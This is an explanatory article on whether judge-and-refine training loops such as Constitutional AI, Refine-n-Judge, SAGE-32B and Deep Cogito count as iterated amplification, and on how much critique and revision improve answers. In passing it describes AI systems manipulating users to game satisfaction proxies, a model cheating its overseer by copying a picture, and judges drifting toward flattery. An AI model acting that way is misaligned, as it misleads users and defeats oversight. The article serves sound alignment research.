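# Judge-and-refine distillation as a practical form of iterated amplification and distillation

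## What are iterated amplification and judge-and-refine distillation?

Iterated amplification and distillation is a scheme for training AI systems that are more capable than the people supervising them. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher then at OpenAI, developed it in the second half of the 2010s. Each round of training has two steps. Amplification calls the current model several times to get better output than one call gives, which is slow and takes more compute. Distillation then trains a model to produce that better output directly. The next round starts with the resulting model.

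Many developers now train language models with a loop that resembles this. A model answers a prompt, a critic (the same model or another one) describes what is wrong with the answer, a model revises it, and a judge, usually also a model, compares the versions. The developers then train on the better versions. Judge-and-refine distillation is a name for such loops. Christiano argued that models trained with the original scheme would stay aligned, meaning that they would keep trying to do what their users want. A model that is aligned in this sense can still misunderstand a request or make mistakes in carrying it out.

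### Supervising work that people cannot check

Every training method needs some signal of how well the model is doing. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, sorted tasks by where that signal can come from. A program can determine from the rules who won a game of Go, and a person can label an image or judge whether a car drove well. Other tasks are "beyond human scale", such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network. One person can't do these tasks or understand enough of them to judge someone else's attempt. The signal could in principle come from results, but it may take ten years to learn how well a transit system serves its city.

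Developers who lack a good signal usually use a proxy, something measurable that tends to correlate with what they want. Optimising hard for the proxy can break that correlation, an effect known as Goodhart's law. Christiano and colleagues give the example of user satisfaction as a proxy for long-term benefit to society. A system that maximises satisfaction scores may learn to keep up fraudulent appearances or manipulate users into rating it highly.

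People already struggle with some supervision tasks. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters on 3,957 items, which included checking facts, spotting deceptive answers and recognising unsafe plans by AI agents. Committees of three unaided raters were right on 62.5% of the items, and Sonnet, an Anthropic model, was right on 65.3%. The researchers deliberately chose datasets on which a screening model scored below 70%, so these figures describe hard cases and are weak evidence about routine ones.

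The second difficulty is quantity. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, cite reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. They expect the volume to overwhelm human reviewers long before the work becomes too difficult for experts to understand. Researchers use the term scalable oversight for both difficulties, and Bodkin and colleagues quote a definition for each. Amodei and co-authors (2016) wrote of making effective use of limited human oversight, and Bowman and co-authors (2022) of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills. Iterated amplification is one of several proposed remedies. It gives the human supervisor copies of the model in training as assistants.

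### Amplify and Distill

Call the human H and the current model A. Amplify(H, A) is the composite system in which H works on a task with the help of many copies of A, plus aids such as external memory. Distill takes a slow expert of this kind and returns a fast model that has learned to do what the expert does. One round of the scheme is then

A[n+1] = Distill(Amplify(H, A[n]))

where n counts the rounds. The overseer, which supplies the standard the new model learns from, is the whole team Amplify(H, A[n]). The pattern follows AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, whose network learned to predict the moves that a slow search using that same network had settled on.

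Amplification could work in many ways. Christiano and colleagues chose decomposition, in which H splits a question into subquestions, copies of the model answer them separately, and H combines the results. For example, to choose between two designs for a transit system, H might ask which design is more useful, which costs more, and what could go wrong with each. The question about usefulness can be split further into which groups of passengers each design serves badly, how much traffic to expect, and how often the service will fail. Combining the answers requires value judgements, such as how much risk is acceptable. There is no external score for these judgements, so the model learns them from how H combines the answers.

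According to the paper, the team need not work efficiently, because ten copies that together do 10% better than one copy still provide something to learn from. The paper tests the method on small algorithmic puzzles, with a hand-written program in place of the human.

Ajeya Cotra's *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018), a widely circulated summary, explains the loop using the example of a personal assistant. A human, H, begins by training the first model, A[0], to imitate how H understands instructions, writes emails and puts together a meeting schedule. A[0] can't do anything that H can't, but it runs much faster and can run in many copies at once.

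In the first round, H manages a client's affairs with the help of several copies of A[0]. One copy looks for the best time for the recurring team meetings, another works out what to order for lunch, and another balances the client's budget. H reads their results and decides what to do. This takes far more time and computing than a single call to A[0], but produces better decisions. In the distillation step, the developers record the team's responses and train A[1] to give the same responses on its own, without dividing the work among copies. Christiano and colleagues point out that A[1] may reach its answers in quite a different way from the team.

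In the second round, H works with copies of A[1]. If distillation went well, each copy does about as well as the whole first team, so H can hand out larger pieces. One copy might organise the week and another a conference trip, while a third looks for clashes between the two plans. A[2] learns from this stronger team. A commenter on Cotra's post calculated that if H always uses two copies and the starting model is no help, A[n] in effect imitates a group of 2ⁿ − 1 people. That is one person after the first round, three after the second and 1,023 after the tenth. The calculation assumes perfect imitation in every round.

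Two points in Cotra's account confused readers. First, one reader thought that the trained system replaces H and proposed rewriting the pseudocode to match. Another replied that H is the same human throughout and only the helpers improve. Second, Cotra assumes that A[0] is already close to human level, which a commenter called misleading. The scheme doesn't need this assumption. If the starting model is random, H ignores the useless helpers, so Amplify(H, A) is equivalent to H alone and the first round is ordinary learning from a person. The model then learns the easy answers and H uses them to give slightly better ones, so the model "chases this moving target", as Christiano and colleagues put it.

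### The safety argument

Cotra presents iterated amplification as a way around a trade-off between ability and safety. Developers can reward a model for good outcomes and let it find its own methods. Such a model may outperform people, but it would be safe only if its objective completely stated what people care about, and an objective that is almost right could still lead to disaster. Developers can instead train the model to imitate people closely, which lowers the risk but limits the model to roughly human ability. Iterated amplification tries to exceed human ability through a series of cautious steps. At each step, a model learns from an expert only somewhat better than the previous model.

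Christiano's case that the result would be aligned rests on three premises.

1. Amplification preserves alignment.
2. Distillation preserves alignment, as long as the expert is "smart enough" relative to the model that learns from it.
3. Amplification produces experts that are smart enough.

Premise 1 concerns the team. Even if the manager and assistants all mean well, together they could produce a plan that serves a goal none of them had. Cotra's reason for hope is that each copy still makes every individual decision as a human assistant would.

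Premise 2 concerns training, which can give a model aims that its overseer never had, or lose part of what the overseer cared about. The condition about the expert is needed because a learner can have information about its own work that the overseer lacks. Christiano's example is a model whose task is to draw an original picture, but which can cheat by altering an existing one. To rule that out, an overseer has to compare the drawing with every existing picture, so even an overseer somewhat cleverer than the model may reward the copy. Premise 3 is that a human with many copies of the last model has enough of an advantage over the next one.

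Together, the premises give an argument by induction. The starting point is aligned because it is a well-intentioned human or a model that faithfully imitates one. If A[n] is aligned, then by premise 1 Amplify(H, A[n]) is aligned too. By premise 3, the amplified system is smart enough to train the next model, A[n+1], so by premise 2 A[n+1] is also aligned. The same reasoning applies to A[n+2] and every later model.

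For the induction to work, "aligned" must include helping to oversee the next model in a way that keeps that model aligned too. Good behaviour alone is not enough, because a model might behave well merely because it is too weak to do damage, and that behaviour would not pass to a stronger successor. Christiano offered the premises as goals and did not claim to have proved them. He expected one of the two steps, amplification or distillation, to contain nearly all of the difficulty.

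The premises also don't establish how capable the final model will be. Cotra therefore adds a separate requirement that at least some human experts can keep improving through delegation until they can solve any problem. With an expert who can't, the process would stall at some level of ability, even if the model stayed aligned.

The study by Shi and colleagues roughly measures how well a human works with a model's help. In one condition, Google's Gemini divided each task into subtasks, filled in the answers it was confident of and left the rest to the rater. Committee accuracy rose from 62.5% to 64.5%, a little above the roughly 63% that Gemini scored alone, which may just count as helping. But the raters became worse at correcting Gemini's mistakes, which is the reason to have a human in the team. On the questions that Gemini got wrong when working alone, the committees' accuracy fell from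 36.2% to 21.8%.

This is a weak test of amplification. The raters were crowd workers, the model divided up the task where Christiano has the human do it, and on one dataset the model had filled in 96% of the subtasks before the rater began. The researchers also warn that their comparison between conditions does not isolate the effect of the assistance. Still, the test illustrates how the argument could fail. If H mostly accepts what the copies propose, the team's standard is close to the model's own and includes its mistakes.

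### A judge-and-refine loop on one prompt

Suppose a tenant asks a language model to write an email telling the landlord that the heating failed on Monday. The model's draft is polite and long. It opens with a paragraph of apologies and doesn't include a request for a repair date.

The critic gets the prompt and the draft and writes a short comment saying that the apologies bury the problem, the email leaves out when the heating failed, and the landlord has nothing definite to reply to. The model then revises the email using this comment. The new email gives the fault and the day in its first sentence and asks for an engineer by Friday. Next the judge compares the two emails, perhaps against a written list of what a good answer should do, and prefers the revision. The developers add the tenant's request and the revised email to the training data. They normally leave out the critic's comment,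 because they want a model that writes an email like the revision straight away, without a critic. They repeat this over many thousands of prompts, train the model on the results, and may then start another round with the new model.

The developers can train on the collected data in several ways. Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on a fairly small set of chosen examples, so that similar answers become more probable. In our example, the model would learn to reproduce the revised email. The developers can also keep the draft and store a preference pair, which is one prompt with a better and a worse answer. A reward model learns from many such pairs to predict the judge's preferences as a score. In reinforcement learning, the model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the model towards answers that score well. Direct preference optimisation,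 or DPO, trains on the pairs without a separate reward model. In all these methods, the model being trained is called the policy and is treated as a probability distribution over possible answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) is a book-length introduction to this family of methods. The preferences originally came from people, but in a judge-and-refine loop a model supplies most or all of them.

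Critique and revision, the first half of the loop, can also be used alone. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, credits a 2023 method named Self-Refine with formalising how a model criticises and revises its own output. Self-Refine doesn't change the model's parameters, so it improves only the current answer. The process becomes a judge-and-refine loop only when the results are used for training.

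*SAGE-32B* (2026) describes a full loop for a model that carries out tasks with software tools. The model, called the student, attempts a task. If it succeeds, the attempt goes into the training data as a good example. If it fails, a separate teacher model writes a critique and then a corrected attempt. The corrected attempt goes into the data as a good example, and the failed attempt, with the critique attached, as a bad one. The student is then trained on this data with DPO, and the loop repeats. The paper calls this algorithm "Reflective Distillation with Critic Amplification". It differs from the email example in two ways that matter when comparing it with Christiano's scheme. Success or failure at the task replaces a judge's opinion, and the better attempts come from another model, whereas Christiano would use copies of the student.

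### Form and safety

Researchers disagree on how close current practice comes to the original proposals, partly because they differ on which methods to count. Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case in which a frontier laboratory has used scalable oversight protocols in production. Shi and colleagues list iterated amplification as one such proposal alongside Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model on its own critiques and revisions, and they also count Constitutional AI among the methods that shape models today.

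The claim that judge-and-refine distillation is a form of iterated amplification combines two questions. The first is whether critique and revision amount to an Amplify step, training on the result amounts to a Distill step, and the new model starts the next round. A description of the training procedure is enough to answer this. It is not enough to answer the second question, which is whether premises 1 to 3 still hold once a model has taken over most of the judging from H. For example, if the judge slightly prefers emails that flatter the landlord, each new model could flatter a little more than the last, even if the loop matches Christiano's equation in every round.

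## Does a judge-and-refine loop have the structure of iterated amplification?

Whether a judge-and-refine loop has the structure of iterated amplification depends on how broadly the term is defined. Christiano has used it for a very wide family of training procedures, while his 2018 paper with Shlegeris and Amodei describes one procedure in detail. Constitutional AI and similar loops fit the wide family fairly easily, but none of the four loops discussed below is known to match the 2018 procedure.

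### A broad test and a narrow test

In the broad sense, iterated amplification is any training procedure that combines amplification, which makes an agent more capable, with distillation, which uses a strong expert to train an efficient agent. The newly trained agent then goes into the next round of amplification. Developers can start from an agent that is already aligned, or design the amplification step to work from any starting point. Christiano considers decomposition the main candidate for amplification but allows for many others. He also doesn't consider the human essential. He finds it reasonably likely that the process will start from a simple "core" of corrigible reasoning, meaning reasoning that leaves an AI system open to correction.

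Christiano meant this definition mostly as a tool for analysis. He wanted it to capture the most natural way of training with current machine learning techniques, and he expected developers to arrive at it without reading his work. Some had already done so with AlphaGo Zero and with expert iteration, in which developers repeatedly fine-tune a model on the best outputs of a search that uses the model. Both appeared at about the same time as Christiano's proposal.

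Debate, in which AI systems argue against each other before a human judge, doesn't obviously fit even the broad test, although Christiano expects debate and iterated amplification to succeed or fail together. Revision without training doesn't fit either, because distillation is a training step. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of self-improving AI agents, is less strict and also counts reusable changes to the software around a model as lasting improvement.

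The narrow test comes from the procedure that Christiano and colleagues published. It has four requirements.

1. A human, or a model trained to imitate one, coordinates the copies.
2. The coordinator breaks each question into subquestions.
3. Training continues for many rounds, and the team improves along with the model.
4. No external objective defines a good answer.

In the 2018 design, a model trained to imitate the human, H, can take H's place, so H does not have to take part in every example. The researchers recorded how H chose subquestions and combined the answers, then trained a predictor, H′, to make the same choices. H′ generated the data for training the main model. This saves a lot of work because H only has to demonstrate how to break questions down. In the paper's puzzles, where a program played H, each task required between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to H, while learning the answers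 directly took tens of millions of examples. The researchers had to keep updating H′ throughout training because the copies of the main model kept giving new kinds of answers for it to respond to.

Christiano and colleagues call requirement 4 the key difference from expert iteration, where the search optimizes an external objective such as winning at Go.

A loop can fail the narrow test and still be a reasonable variant of the scheme. Christiano and colleagues used plain imitation in their experiments, but they expected that in many important applications developers would learn a reward function from the amplified system and train the model to maximise it. However, the more a loop departs from the 2018 procedure, the less the arguments for that procedure apply to it.

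### How Constitutional AI works

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, wanted to train a harmless assistant without human labels identifying harmful responses. They also wanted it to explain its objections, because their earlier assistants had often refused evasively. The only human supervision for harmlessness was a short list of written principles, the "constitution", and a few worked examples. The largest models in the study had 52 billion parameters.

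The first stage starts with an assistant trained only to be helpful, so it goes along with harmful requests. The researchers gave it prompts from red teaming, in which people try to provoke a model into bad behaviour. In one example, a user wants to get into a neighbour's wifi and the assistant recommends an app. The researchers drew one of 16 principles at random and told the assistant to use it to criticise its own response. The assistant wrote that hacking a neighbour's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal. They then told it to rewrite the response without the harmful content, and the new version advised against hacking.

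Each revised response has the same format as the original, so it could be critiqued and revised again using another randomly chosen principle. The researchers did this four times for each prompt. The models sometimes wrote a critique where a revision should have been, or the reverse, so the researchers used worked examples to prevent this.

Bai and colleagues then fine-tuned a model on the prompts and revised responses, leaving out the critiques. This model had been pretrained to predict text but not trained as an assistant. In their overview, they mention only the final revisions, but in their detailed method they include the revisions from all four steps. People wrote 42,496 of the 182,831 red-teaming prompts, and a model wrote the rest. To keep the new model useful, the researchers also added the helpful assistant's responses to 135,296 ordinary prompts.

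In the second stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two responses to each harmful prompt. A separate feedback model, normally a pretrained one, received both responses as a multiple-choice question, along with one of another 16 principles. One principle was to choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely ...". The researchers used the feedback model's probabilities for the two options as the label, so a narrow preference counted for less than a strong one. They trained a reward model on 182,831 of these AI comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness. They then used reinforcement learning to train the model from the first stage to score well with the reward model.

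In a variant, the feedback model reasoned step by step before it chose. It then gave almost every choice a probability near 100%, and models trained with these probabilities as labels gave more extreme responses. Limiting the probabilities to between 40% and 60% produced better results.

### What Bai and colleagues found

The researchers scored the revisions with reward models trained only on human judgements. Harmlessness scores rose with each of the four revisions, while helpfulness scores fell. The researchers warn that these scores become less reliable at the high end. When they read samples themselves, they found that the first revision removed most of the harmful content and later ones made only small changes.

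Bai and colleagues also tried asking for a revision without a critique. Small models wrote less harmful revisions when they criticised the response first, but for large models the critique made no noticeable difference. Many of the critiques were inaccurate or exaggerated. In one sequence, which began with a question about stealing from a grocery store, the second critique described the revised response as perfect. The fourth was that talk of illegality might be too intense for young children, although the conversation didn't involve any. Bai and colleagues kept the critiques partly because they make the model's reasoning easier to inspect. For the comparison with Christiano's scheme, the result without critiques suggests that most of the gain in large models came from a second attempt guided by a principle, rather than from the critique.

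Crowdworkers then compared the finished models in conversation and found the second-stage model significantly more harmless than the assistants trained on human feedback, without a great loss of helpfulness. Part of this advantage may come from the instructions, which told crowdworkers to prefer a response that explained its objection over an evasive one if both were equally harmless. The older human labels used to train one of the other assistants probably rewarded evasion. With too much reinforcement learning, models became harsh or added stock phrases, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", to most of their responses to red-teaming prompts.

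### Amplify, Distill and H in Constitutional AI

The first stage has a recognisable Amplify step. To produce a fourth revision, the researchers call the helpful assistant nine times, once for the first response and eight times for the critiques and revisions, whereas an ordinary response takes one call. Fine-tuning on the results is the Distill step, since the new model learns to give responses like the revised ones straight away.

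The counterpart of H is harder to identify. On questions of harm, people only wrote the principles and the worked examples, before training began. They didn't divide up questions, read critiques or choose between revisions. H′ in the 2018 procedure also stands in for a person, but it learns from that person's decisions on actual questions and changes as the copies change. The constitution stays the same throughout, and a model decides what each principle means in a particular case. People do more in judging helpfulness, where their comparisons train the reward model directly.

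The second stage resembles the reward-function variant that Christiano and colleagues expected. The feedback model and its principles act as the overseer, and the reward model is distilled from their judgements. However, the feedback model is not a copy of the model in training. The reward model also stays fixed during reinforcement learning, whereas the policy's target in Christiano's scheme changes as training proceeds.

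The published procedure runs each stage once. The second stage begins with the model from the first, so a generous reader could count two rounds, but that model never goes back through critique and revision. Bai and colleagues mention repeated training with fresh AI feedback as future work. They cite the 2018 paper as one proposal for scaling supervision and thank Christiano for discussions, but don't present Constitutional AI as an instance of iterated amplification.

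*Beyond Self-Consistency* (2026) has a formal account of what further rounds would add. Let μ[0] be the distribution of the starting model's first answers, and let T be the effect of one revision by that model. If each round trains the model to give the revised answer first, and the model imitates it perfectly, then after n rounds the distribution of first answers is

μ[n] = μ[0] Tⁿ

After n rounds, the trained model's first answer is what the starting model would have reached after n revisions, and its second answer corresponds to n + 1 revisions. Each round therefore saves one revision, so ten rounds save ten. This is slow compared with delegation to two copies, where perfect imitation gave the equivalent of 1,023 people after ten rounds.

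Growth is slow because the way of revising, T, stays the same. Developers can also train the model to revise better, so that one revision improves an answer as much as several did before. This training alone should leave the first answer unchanged, but in experiments the first answer improved too, because answering and revising depend on the same parameters. The Accelerated Distillation method deliberately links the two skills by using the improved way of revising to produce the next target for first answers. This is closer to Christiano's loop, in which better helpers make a better team. The gains end once first answers and revised answers approach the same distribution, since revising then adds nothing.

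### Refine-n-Judge

In Constitutional AI, judging happens after the revisions, in a separate stage. *Refine-n-Judge* (Cayir, Tao and colleagues, 2025) puts it inside the revision process. A single model, such as Meta's Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, writes feedback on an answer and refines the answer. The same model then judges whether the new version is better, based on accuracy, completeness, clarity, conciseness and relevance. If the new version is judged better, the model refines that one next. Otherwise, the process stops and keeps the previous version. The process allows at most ten refinements.

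The judge prevents some bad revisions. When GPT-4 compared answers refined with and without the judge, it favored neither clearly after one or two refinements. After more refinements, it chose the answers refined with the judge up to 72.5% of the time. Without the judge, the model continued refining even when this added nothing, and in one example the answer kept getting longer.

Cayir and colleagues also tested the judge's consistency by showing it the same pairs of successive answers ten times in random order. It always chose the same winner between the original answer and the first refinement, but agreement dropped to 80% within the first four refinements. Between the last accepted answer and the one it had rejected, agreement was close to 50%, about what chance would produce. The decision to stop is therefore largely random, although the two answers may by then be about equally good.

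For the distillation step, the researchers took answers from a public dataset, refined them and fine-tuned two Llama models on the final versions. Four AI judges compared these models with ones fine-tuned on the original answers. The model trained on refined answers won 61.6% to 69.3% of the time at 8 billion parameters and 68.5% to 72.1% at 70 billion, depending on the judge. The abstract gives a higher figure, over 74%.

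Refine-n-Judge has both parts that the broad test requires, but only for one round. Cayir and colleagues say their method is suitable for a continuous improvement loop, but they do not run one. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) describes one loop of this general kind, in which a model learns from its own judgements over several rounds.

It also matters which model trains on the refined answers. If the 70-billion-parameter model refines the answers and then trains on them, it learns from an amplified version of itself, whereas the 8-billion-parameter model would be learning from a larger model. Lambert notes that "distillation" in everyday use means training a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one. This doesn't need an Amplify step, and improving the smaller model doesn't improve the model that wrote the answers.

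On the narrow test, Refine-n-Judge satisfies only requirement 4, because the judge relies on general criteria rather than an external score. Humans contribute a set of prompts, and the model always refines the whole answer. Cayir and colleagues did not test alignment. In a short ethics note, they warn that the process could strengthen a model's biases, and that developers who use it to make models more engaging should take care to avoid manipulation.

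### Two projects that use Christiano's name

*SAGE-32B* calls its method "Iterative Distillation", abbreviates it to IDA and claims that it mirrors the techniques of Christiano and colleagues. The student model is first trained by ordinary distillation on five million examples of a teacher carrying out tasks. It then enters a loop in which a teacher model criticises and corrects its failed attempts. The main text names DeepSeek as the teacher, but according to an appendix, Gemini 1.5 Pro generated part of the training data. The paper is also inconsistent about the model's weights, which the abstract describes as being released and a passage near the end describes as withheld.

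The loop repeats, and the current student attempts the tasks in every pass, so the training data change as the student improves. The developers don't give the number of passes. The teacher stays the same even as the student gets better. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, describes distillation as self-improvement when the teacher and the student are the same model. For example, STaR, a 2022 method, generates many lines of reasoning, keeps those that lead to the correct answer and trains the model on them. SAGE-32B learns this way from its own successful attempts. When it fails, it learns by ordinary distillation, with a stronger model providing the answers. It passes the broad test only if the amplified system can consist of a student and an outside expert.

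On the narrow test, SAGE-32B is further from Christiano's procedure than Constitutional AI, despite the name. An attempt counts as good if it succeeds in the task environment, and a later stage of reinforcement learning rewards code that runs and does what the user wanted. These are external objectives, like those in expert iteration. The finished model has learned to break a user's request into steps, but in the published loop the teacher corrects an attempt as a whole.

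The developers report that leaving out the IDA training reduced success from 64.2% to 48.0% on operating system tasks and from 78.0% to 65.4% on database tasks. These results measure ability. For safety, the developers automatically marked attempts with dangerous commands or leaks of personal data as bad examples, and they used DPO to train the model to refuse unsafe requests. They show two refusals, including one of a request to delete an entire file system, but report no overall refusal rate. They chose not to train the model to refuse controversial requests that aren't harmful, and instead relied on the sandbox, the isolated environment in which the model runs, to limit what it can do.

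Deep Cogito, a company in San Francisco, makes the stronger claim that it trained five models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, using "Iterated Distillation and Amplification". *Cogito v1 Preview* (2025), which introduced the models, calls this an alignment strategy that isn't limited by the overseer's intelligence. Each round uses more computation to reach a better solution and then trains the model to reach it directly, which is almost exactly Christiano's broad definition. The only detail about amplification is in a footnote, which compares it to step-by-step reasoning, checking answers and sampling several responses. Deep Cogito doesn't give the number of rounds or explain how it recognises a better solution when no program can check one, though it also applies the method outside mathematics and coding.

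Deep Cogito's later announcement, *Cogito v2 Preview* (2025), compares the company's method to AlphaGo, with reasoning in place of the search through possible moves. The aim is a model that can guess where a long chain of reasoning would lead without writing it out. Deep Cogito also gave the largest of the four new models, with 671 billion parameters, a training signal on the reasoning itself, and that model's chains of reasoning were 60% shorter than DeepSeek R1's. In VentureBeat's *Deep Cogito goes big releasing 4 new open source hybrid reasoning models*, chief executive Drishan Arora describes the plan as running the models, learning from their reasoning, distilling it and repeating the loop. Deep Cogito's *Introducing Cogito v2.1* (2025) no longer uses Christiano's term and attributes the results to process supervision, a training signal on the steps of reasoning as well as the answer.

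Outsiders can't check much of this. The European Open Source AI Index, in its entry *Cogito* (2026), found no training code for version 2.1, no sources for the data used after pretraining and no scientific paper, though the entry names the wrong company as the developer. The published evaluations measure ability, not alignment. Deep Cogito repeats the phrase "alignment strategy" in the documentation of a 14-billion-parameter model but reports no test of alignment there either. In its second announcement, the company acknowledges a need for techniques that can reliably supervise systems much smarter than humans, but doesn't describe any.

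Deep Cogito's use of "alignment" also leaves out a central part of Christiano's scheme. Both want models that become more capable than their human overseer. But in Christiano's scheme, H takes part in every team that trains a new model, directly or through H′, which is supposed to carry human aims into each round. Deep Cogito explains how its models could surpass an overseer, but not what would carry human aims into training in place of H.

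### Results of the two tests

The table below applies both tests to the four cases. The first three rows cover the broad test, and the last four cover the narrow test.

| Criterion | Constitutional AI | Refine-n-Judge | SAGE-32B | Deep Cogito |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra model calls improve the output | Yes, critique and revision | Yes, refinement and judging | Yes, mainly through an outside teacher | Yes, with little detail |
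| A model trains on the improved output | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The trained model enters another amplification | Not through critique and revision | No | Yes, with a fixed teacher | Yes, by the company's account |
| Human or human-derived coordinator | Written principles only | Written criteria only | No | Not disclosed |
| Decomposition | No | No | Not in the published loop | Not disclosed |
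| Many rounds | No | No | Several passes, number not given | Number not given |
| No external objective | Met | Met | Not met | Not disclosed |

Constitutional AI and Refine-n-Judge contain the parts of iterated amplification but do not use the trained model to start another round. If they did, both would fully meet the broad definition. SAGE-32B does take this step, but it adds a teacher and an external objective. Deep Cogito may match the broad definition most closely, although this judgment relies on the company's own short descriptions.

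Passing the broad test does not show that Christiano's three premises hold: that amplification preserves alignment, that distillation preserves it, and that amplification makes the expert smart enough. AlphaGo Zero also passes, though its training has nothing to do with whether a system is trying to do what people want. In Constitutional AI, Bai and colleagues warn that their method also makes it easier to train harmful systems. If developers replaced the 16 principles with instructions to deceive the user, the model would still criticise and revise its responses, a judge would still compare them and training would still follow, so every entry in the Constitutional AI column would stay the same.

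## Does critique and revision make a model better than it is alone?

Premise 3 of Christiano's argument is that amplification makes the expert smart enough to train the next model. A judge-and-refine loop can meet this premise only if its refined answers are better than the model's single-call answers, since otherwise there is no improvement to distil. Better answers are not sufficient, because the loop could still miss the ways in which the next model cheats.

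Whether loops reach this minimum depends mostly on the task and the feedback. Revision usually helps when a model can check its answer against explicit requirements, such as the rules of a puzzle or a required format. A model without outside information often gains little from revising its answers to factual questions and many reasoning problems, and it sometimes replaces right answers with wrong ones.

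### The generation-verification gap

The same parameters produce the answer, the critique and the revision, so it isn't obvious how a model could improve on its own answer. The usual explanation is that judging an answer can be easier than producing it. For example, filling in a sudoku takes search, while checking a completed one only requires looking at each row, column and box.

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, named this advantage the generation-verification gap and measured it. A model answered each question 128 times. The same model then judged every answer, for instance by scoring it from 1 to 10, and the researchers kept only the answers with high scores. The gap is the accuracy of the kept answers minus the accuracy of all the answers:

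gap(f, g) = J(f[g]) − J(f)

Here f is the model that answers, g is the judge, f[g] is the set of f's answers that g keeps, and J is average accuracy. If 50% of all answers are right but 56% of the kept ones are, the gap between J(f[g]) and J(f) is 6 points. If the judge's scores are unrelated to correctness, the gap is zero. Training f on the kept answers should raise its accuracy by at least the gap, minus any accuracy lost in distillation.

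On school maths problems, the smallest models had no gap with almost every method of judging, although they got some of the answers right. For larger models, the gap as a share of the room left for improvement grew steadily with pretraining compute under some methods of judging. When Song and colleagues paired different models, a stronger judge widened the gap, while a stronger answering model narrowed it because its mistakes were harder to detect. A judge that stays the same while the answering model improves should therefore become less useful.

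On trivia questions, the gap stayed below one point for every model, including one that answered 41% of them correctly. A model has either learned a fact or it hasn't, so rechecking its answer adds almost nothing. More unexpectedly, only the largest models had a real gap on small sudoku puzzles, even though the check is simple. One of them, with 72 billion parameters, solved 8.8% of the puzzles, and filtering its answers added 17 points. The smaller models apparently couldn't check answers reliably.

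The researchers also repeated the cycle of answering, judging and training. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same speed for small and large models. Answers also became less varied. When the researchers drew many answers to one question, the chance that at least one was right fell with each round, perhaps because the judge had filtered out correct but unusual answers. In two of the models, part of the first round's improvement came only from learning the required answer format.

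A judge can improve results just by selecting among first attempts, with no revision. In *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, on 500 real software repair tasks. A single attempt solved 67.0% of the tasks. When a system of AI critics and pairwise comparisons chose among eight attempts at each task, the chosen attempts solved 76.4%. Perfect selection would have reached 79.0%, the share of tasks with at least one correct attempt.

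The judge in such a system can be quite weak. Suppose it prefers a right answer to a wrong one with probability ½ + σ. If the developers take the majority of r independent votes, the chance of a wrong choice is at most e^(−2rσ²). With 201 votes, a judge that is right 60% of the time would choose wrongly in fewer than 2% of cases. However, this requires the judge to be better than chance on every pair. If it consistently prefers a certain kind of wrong answer, more votes make the wrong choice more certain. Sunkaraneni and colleagues found cases in which using such a judge did worse than no selection at all. Better information helped in another test, where giving the judge access to the software's code raised the share of solved tasks from 67.0% to 69.6% with the same candidate answers.

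In 89% of the tasks that GPT-5.4 nano still failed after selection, none of the eight attempts was correct. A better judge can't help with those tasks, but revision might, since it produces new answers.

### Fixes, breaks and the value of a judge

Revision can also spoil an answer that was right. In an invented example, a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly. When it revises, it fixes 30% of its wrong answers (12) and breaks 10% of its right ones (6). A judge then compares the original and revised answers to the 18 questions where exactly one of them is right.

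| What the developers keep | Calculation | Correct out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| The first answer | 60 | 60 |
| The revision, always | 60 + 12 − 6 | 66 |
| The choice of a judge that is right 80% of the time | 60 + 9.6 − 1.2 | 68.4 |
| The choice of a judge that guesses | 60 + 6 − 3 | 63 |

The judge that guesses does harm because most of the changes are improvements, and it rejects half of these. A judge that picks correctly with probability p gives 54 + 18p correct answers, which exceeds the 66 from accepting every revision only if p is above two-thirds. A judge that is right 60% of the time is better than chance but still does worse than accepting every revision.

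The balance shifts as the model improves. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, writes the change in accuracy from unjudged revision as

change = (1 − accuracy) × fix rate − accuracy × break rate

With the same rates and a starting accuracy of 90%, revision fixes 3 out of every 100 answers and breaks 9, so accuracy falls to 84%. A judge could prevent the loss, but it would have to be right more than 75% of the time to do better than keeping the first answers.

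This also limits what repetition can achieve. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, show that if the two rates stay constant, accuracy approaches a ceiling of

fix rate ÷ (fix rate + break rate)

whatever the starting accuracy. In the example this is 0.3 ÷ 0.4, or 75%. Accuracy goes from 60% to 66%, then 69.6%, then 71.8%, and at 75% the model breaks as many answers as it fixes. Distillation doesn't raise the ceiling. A model that perfectly imitates the revised answers starts the next round at 66% and reaches 69.6% after one revision, but it is still heading for 75%.

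A good judge raises the accuracy ceiling. A judge that is right 80% of the time accepts 80% of the fixes and 20% of the breaks. This cuts the fix rate to 24% and the break rate to 2%, which raises the ceiling from 75% to about 92%. A judge that guesses halves both rates, so accuracy approaches the same 75% more slowly. If the judge never accepts a break, the ceiling is 100%.

Yang and colleagues tested the formula on eight models and eight sets of questions. They estimated the rates from a single revision and used them to predict accuracy over five revisions. The predictions closely matched the measurements. But they did not train the models between revisions, and training can change both rates. The rates can improve if the model learns to revise well, or get worse if its remaining mistakes are ones it can't detect.

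### Self-correction without outside help

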